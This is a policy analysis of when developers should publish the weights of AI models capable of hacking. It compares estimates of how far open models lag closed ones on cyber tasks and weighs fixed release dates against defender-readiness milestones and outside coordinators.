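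The ranking also changes easily with the inputs. Commey varied thirteen of them and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. In almost a fifth of the combinations where the window was best, it led by less than 0.01.

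These percentages depend on which input values Commey considered plausible, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When the inputs varied within narrow ranges, controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations. With wide ranges it won in 32.3%, nearly as often as immediate publication with safeguards, which won in 33.4%. A developer could therefore get the model to support nearly any decision by choosing suitable ranges.

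The comparison still helps show which facts matter. Controlled access won in only 2.5% of combinations when the assumed harm from amateurs was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. How quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes had a smaller effect. Keeping the model from amateurs may therefore be the stronger reason for delay, but that reason largely disappears once a rival publishes comparable weights, since amateurs can download those too.

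### How far behind are open-weight models?

Commey has no measurements of how quickly adversaries find substitutes, but evaluators measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Their estimates of the lag in hacking ability range from about four months to more than a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model released in June 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks the model did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

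*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in hacking as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. In May, Epoch AI had measured an average lag of four months in general ability.

The longest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from the November 2026 review by Lbath and colleagues. Open models matched closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. Lbath and colleagues also looked for the first documented cases in which AI systems found and confirmed flaws in real software without human help. Open-weight systems did this about 10 months after the first system of any kind, and took about 14 months to do it as accurately as an expert.

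| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Documented work on real software | 10 to 14 months at most |

Lbath and colleagues treat 10 to 14 months as an upper limit on the lag, because a model may be able to do something well before anyone documents it. Individual comparisons can give a much shorter lag. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. In tests of attacks on browser engines, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Anthropic, which ran the tests, sells closed models and so has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous.

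When closed models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported that the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks. AISI had warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag was not a prediction of whether open models would match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview.

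### Why the lag is not the time an adversary needs

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Commey warns that a lag between release dates differs from the time an adversary takes to get a substitute. If adversaries did take four to seven months on average, and defenders still took about five, the defenders' chance of finishing first would be at most 0.45 to 0.59 under Commey's formula.

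An adversary may get a substitute long before the lag has passed. A criminal can rent a hosted model through someone else's account, and an intelligence service may steal the weights or have a model of its own. An adversary also may not need a model as good as the best one. An older open model may be enough to find flaws in neglected software.

Other adversaries will need longer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so most people can't run the full model even though anyone may download it. A group that can afford the machines still has to do work that benchmark scores don't measure, such as integrating the model with its other tools, choosing targets and avoiding detection.

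The lag between closed and open models is also the wrong measure for a developer deciding how long to delay publishing weights. When Z.AI was deciding how long to hold back GLM-5.3, closed models at least as capable already existed. The value of a delay depended on how soon someone else would publish an open model of similar ability, and on whether the likely abusers of GLM-5.3 could already use a closed one. If the next comparable open model was six months away, Z.AI's decision determined when many people would get the capability, but if a rival was about to publish one, a longer wait would have achieved little.

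For the same reason, a developer should separately assess each group it hopes to delay, rather than estimate a single lag in months that hides the differences between them. Commey recommends listing the ways each group could get a substitute and estimating how much the release would add to what that group can already do.

### A date or a milestone?

Even with good estimates of these times, a developer has to decide what will end the closed period. It can announce a date, as Mistral did, or wait until defenders reach certain milestones. Commey recommends milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and help for organisations that could not otherwise deploy a fix.

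The case for milestones follows from the formula, in which a delay's length matters only relative to how fast defenders work. Suppose a developer gives a hacking model to forty software companies on 1 March and promises to publish the weights on 1 June. If only thirty have shipped patches by then, attackers can use the model against the other ten companies' customers, who are still unprotected. If all forty had finished in April, keeping the weights closed until June would have delayed everyone else's access with no security benefit.

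Nobody can quietly move a fixed release date. It protects the public from a developer that would rather keep selling hosted access, but not from one that schedules the release too early. Milestones are easier to manipulate because the developer can define them vaguely, add new ones or decide for itself whether defenders have met them.

Defenders' incentives are a less obvious problem. A software company is safer while the weights stay closed, so if the developer will publish only after the company reports that it is ready, the company has a reason to delay that report. A milestone with no deadline therefore removes the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on vendors. Some milestones may also be impossible to reach. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November, and some old industrial controllers will never be patched.

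A milestone for ending the closed period should be specific enough to check and modest enough to reach. The number of patches is a poor measure, because a company can fix a hundred trivial flaws and leave the one that exposes its customers. Lbath and colleagues recommend that organisations with early access check their most exposed code first, and a milestone could require this. It should also require that patches be installed, not only written. GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack, according to Epoch AI. Publishing the weights of such a model the day after vendors write their patches would be especially risky, because attackers could use it against users who had not yet installed them.

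Combining a fixed date with milestones could avoid the worst failures of each. The developer could set an earliest release date and a list of milestones, and publish the weights once the date had passed and the milestones had been met. It could also set a review date, by which it must either publish or explain which milestone is missing and how much longer it expects to wait. The review would make each extension a deliberate decision without committing the developer to release a dangerous model. It would put less pressure on vendors than Project Zero's deadline does, but forcing publication would harm the public when vendors were late.

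Events outside the developer's control should also bring the review forward. Commey suggests reopening a release decision when comparable foreign weights appear, when running a model becomes much cheaper, or when defenders fail to deploy protection they promised. Costs can fall quickly. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

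A rival's release should prompt a review but not automatically end the closed period. Otherwise, the least cautious developer would decide when every other developer's closed period ended. The rival's model might also be weaker at the tasks that caused concern, as Kimi K3 seems to have been at the hardest exploits. Reviewers have to compare the two models on those tasks before concluding that further delay is pointless.

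### Who should keep the clock?

A developer could partly address quiet postponements by publishing an entry like those in Project Zero's public tracker when a closed period begins. The entry would give the model's name, the planned release date, the milestones and the date of the next review. If the developer missed the release date, everyone would see how late it was and which milestone it gave as the reason. Customers waiting for the weights and defenders hoping for more time could both challenge its reasons.

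Such a clock would work best for a developer that has already announced its plan to publish, since a company that sells only hosted access has no release date to miss. Attackers would also learn when to expect the weights, and an entry stating that hospital software remained unpatched would suggest a target. To avoid this, the public page could report only overall progress, while someone checks the details in confidence.

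That person could be an outside coordinator who works between the parties, much as CERT/CC does between finders and vendors. A coordinator is most clearly needed when the developer, the defenders and the government each hold part of the evidence. Commey makes the laboratory responsible for evidence on the results of harmful fine-tuning, the security community for evidence on how long it takes to go from access to a working patch, and regulators for evidence on the global availability of substitutes. None of them can judge readiness alone, and the laboratory has the strongest commercial interest in the answer.

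The United States has part of what a coordinator would need. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies and ranks them, and sends them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. It had started to receive and rank reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were being fixed, which a coordinator would need. CAISI and AISI could contribute tests of the model and its possible substitutes.

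A government coordinator would have biases of its own. Officials are likely to be blamed more for approving a release that leads to an attack than for a delay that leaves thousands of small companies without a useful tool. An intelligence agency might also want to keep using flaws the model had found. A coordinator that answers to several groups, including open-source maintainers and users of open models, would be less exposed to these pressures but would probably decide more slowly.

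Its authority would also be limited. The American review of new models is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open ones, and no American agency can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Z.AI chose both the length of its delay and the partners who received GLM-5.3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but he had no say in the release date.

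A coordinator that cannot forbid publication could still be useful if it published its judgment of whether defenders were ready. A developer that released the weights against that advice would have to defend its decision, and one that kept delaying after a favourable judgment would find it harder to cite safety as the reason. For this to work, the coordinator must see the model before the weights are released. In July 2026, AISI planned to add Kimi K3 to its comparison of open and closed models only after Moonshot had published the weights. By then, the results could help defenders prepare but could no longer affect the release.
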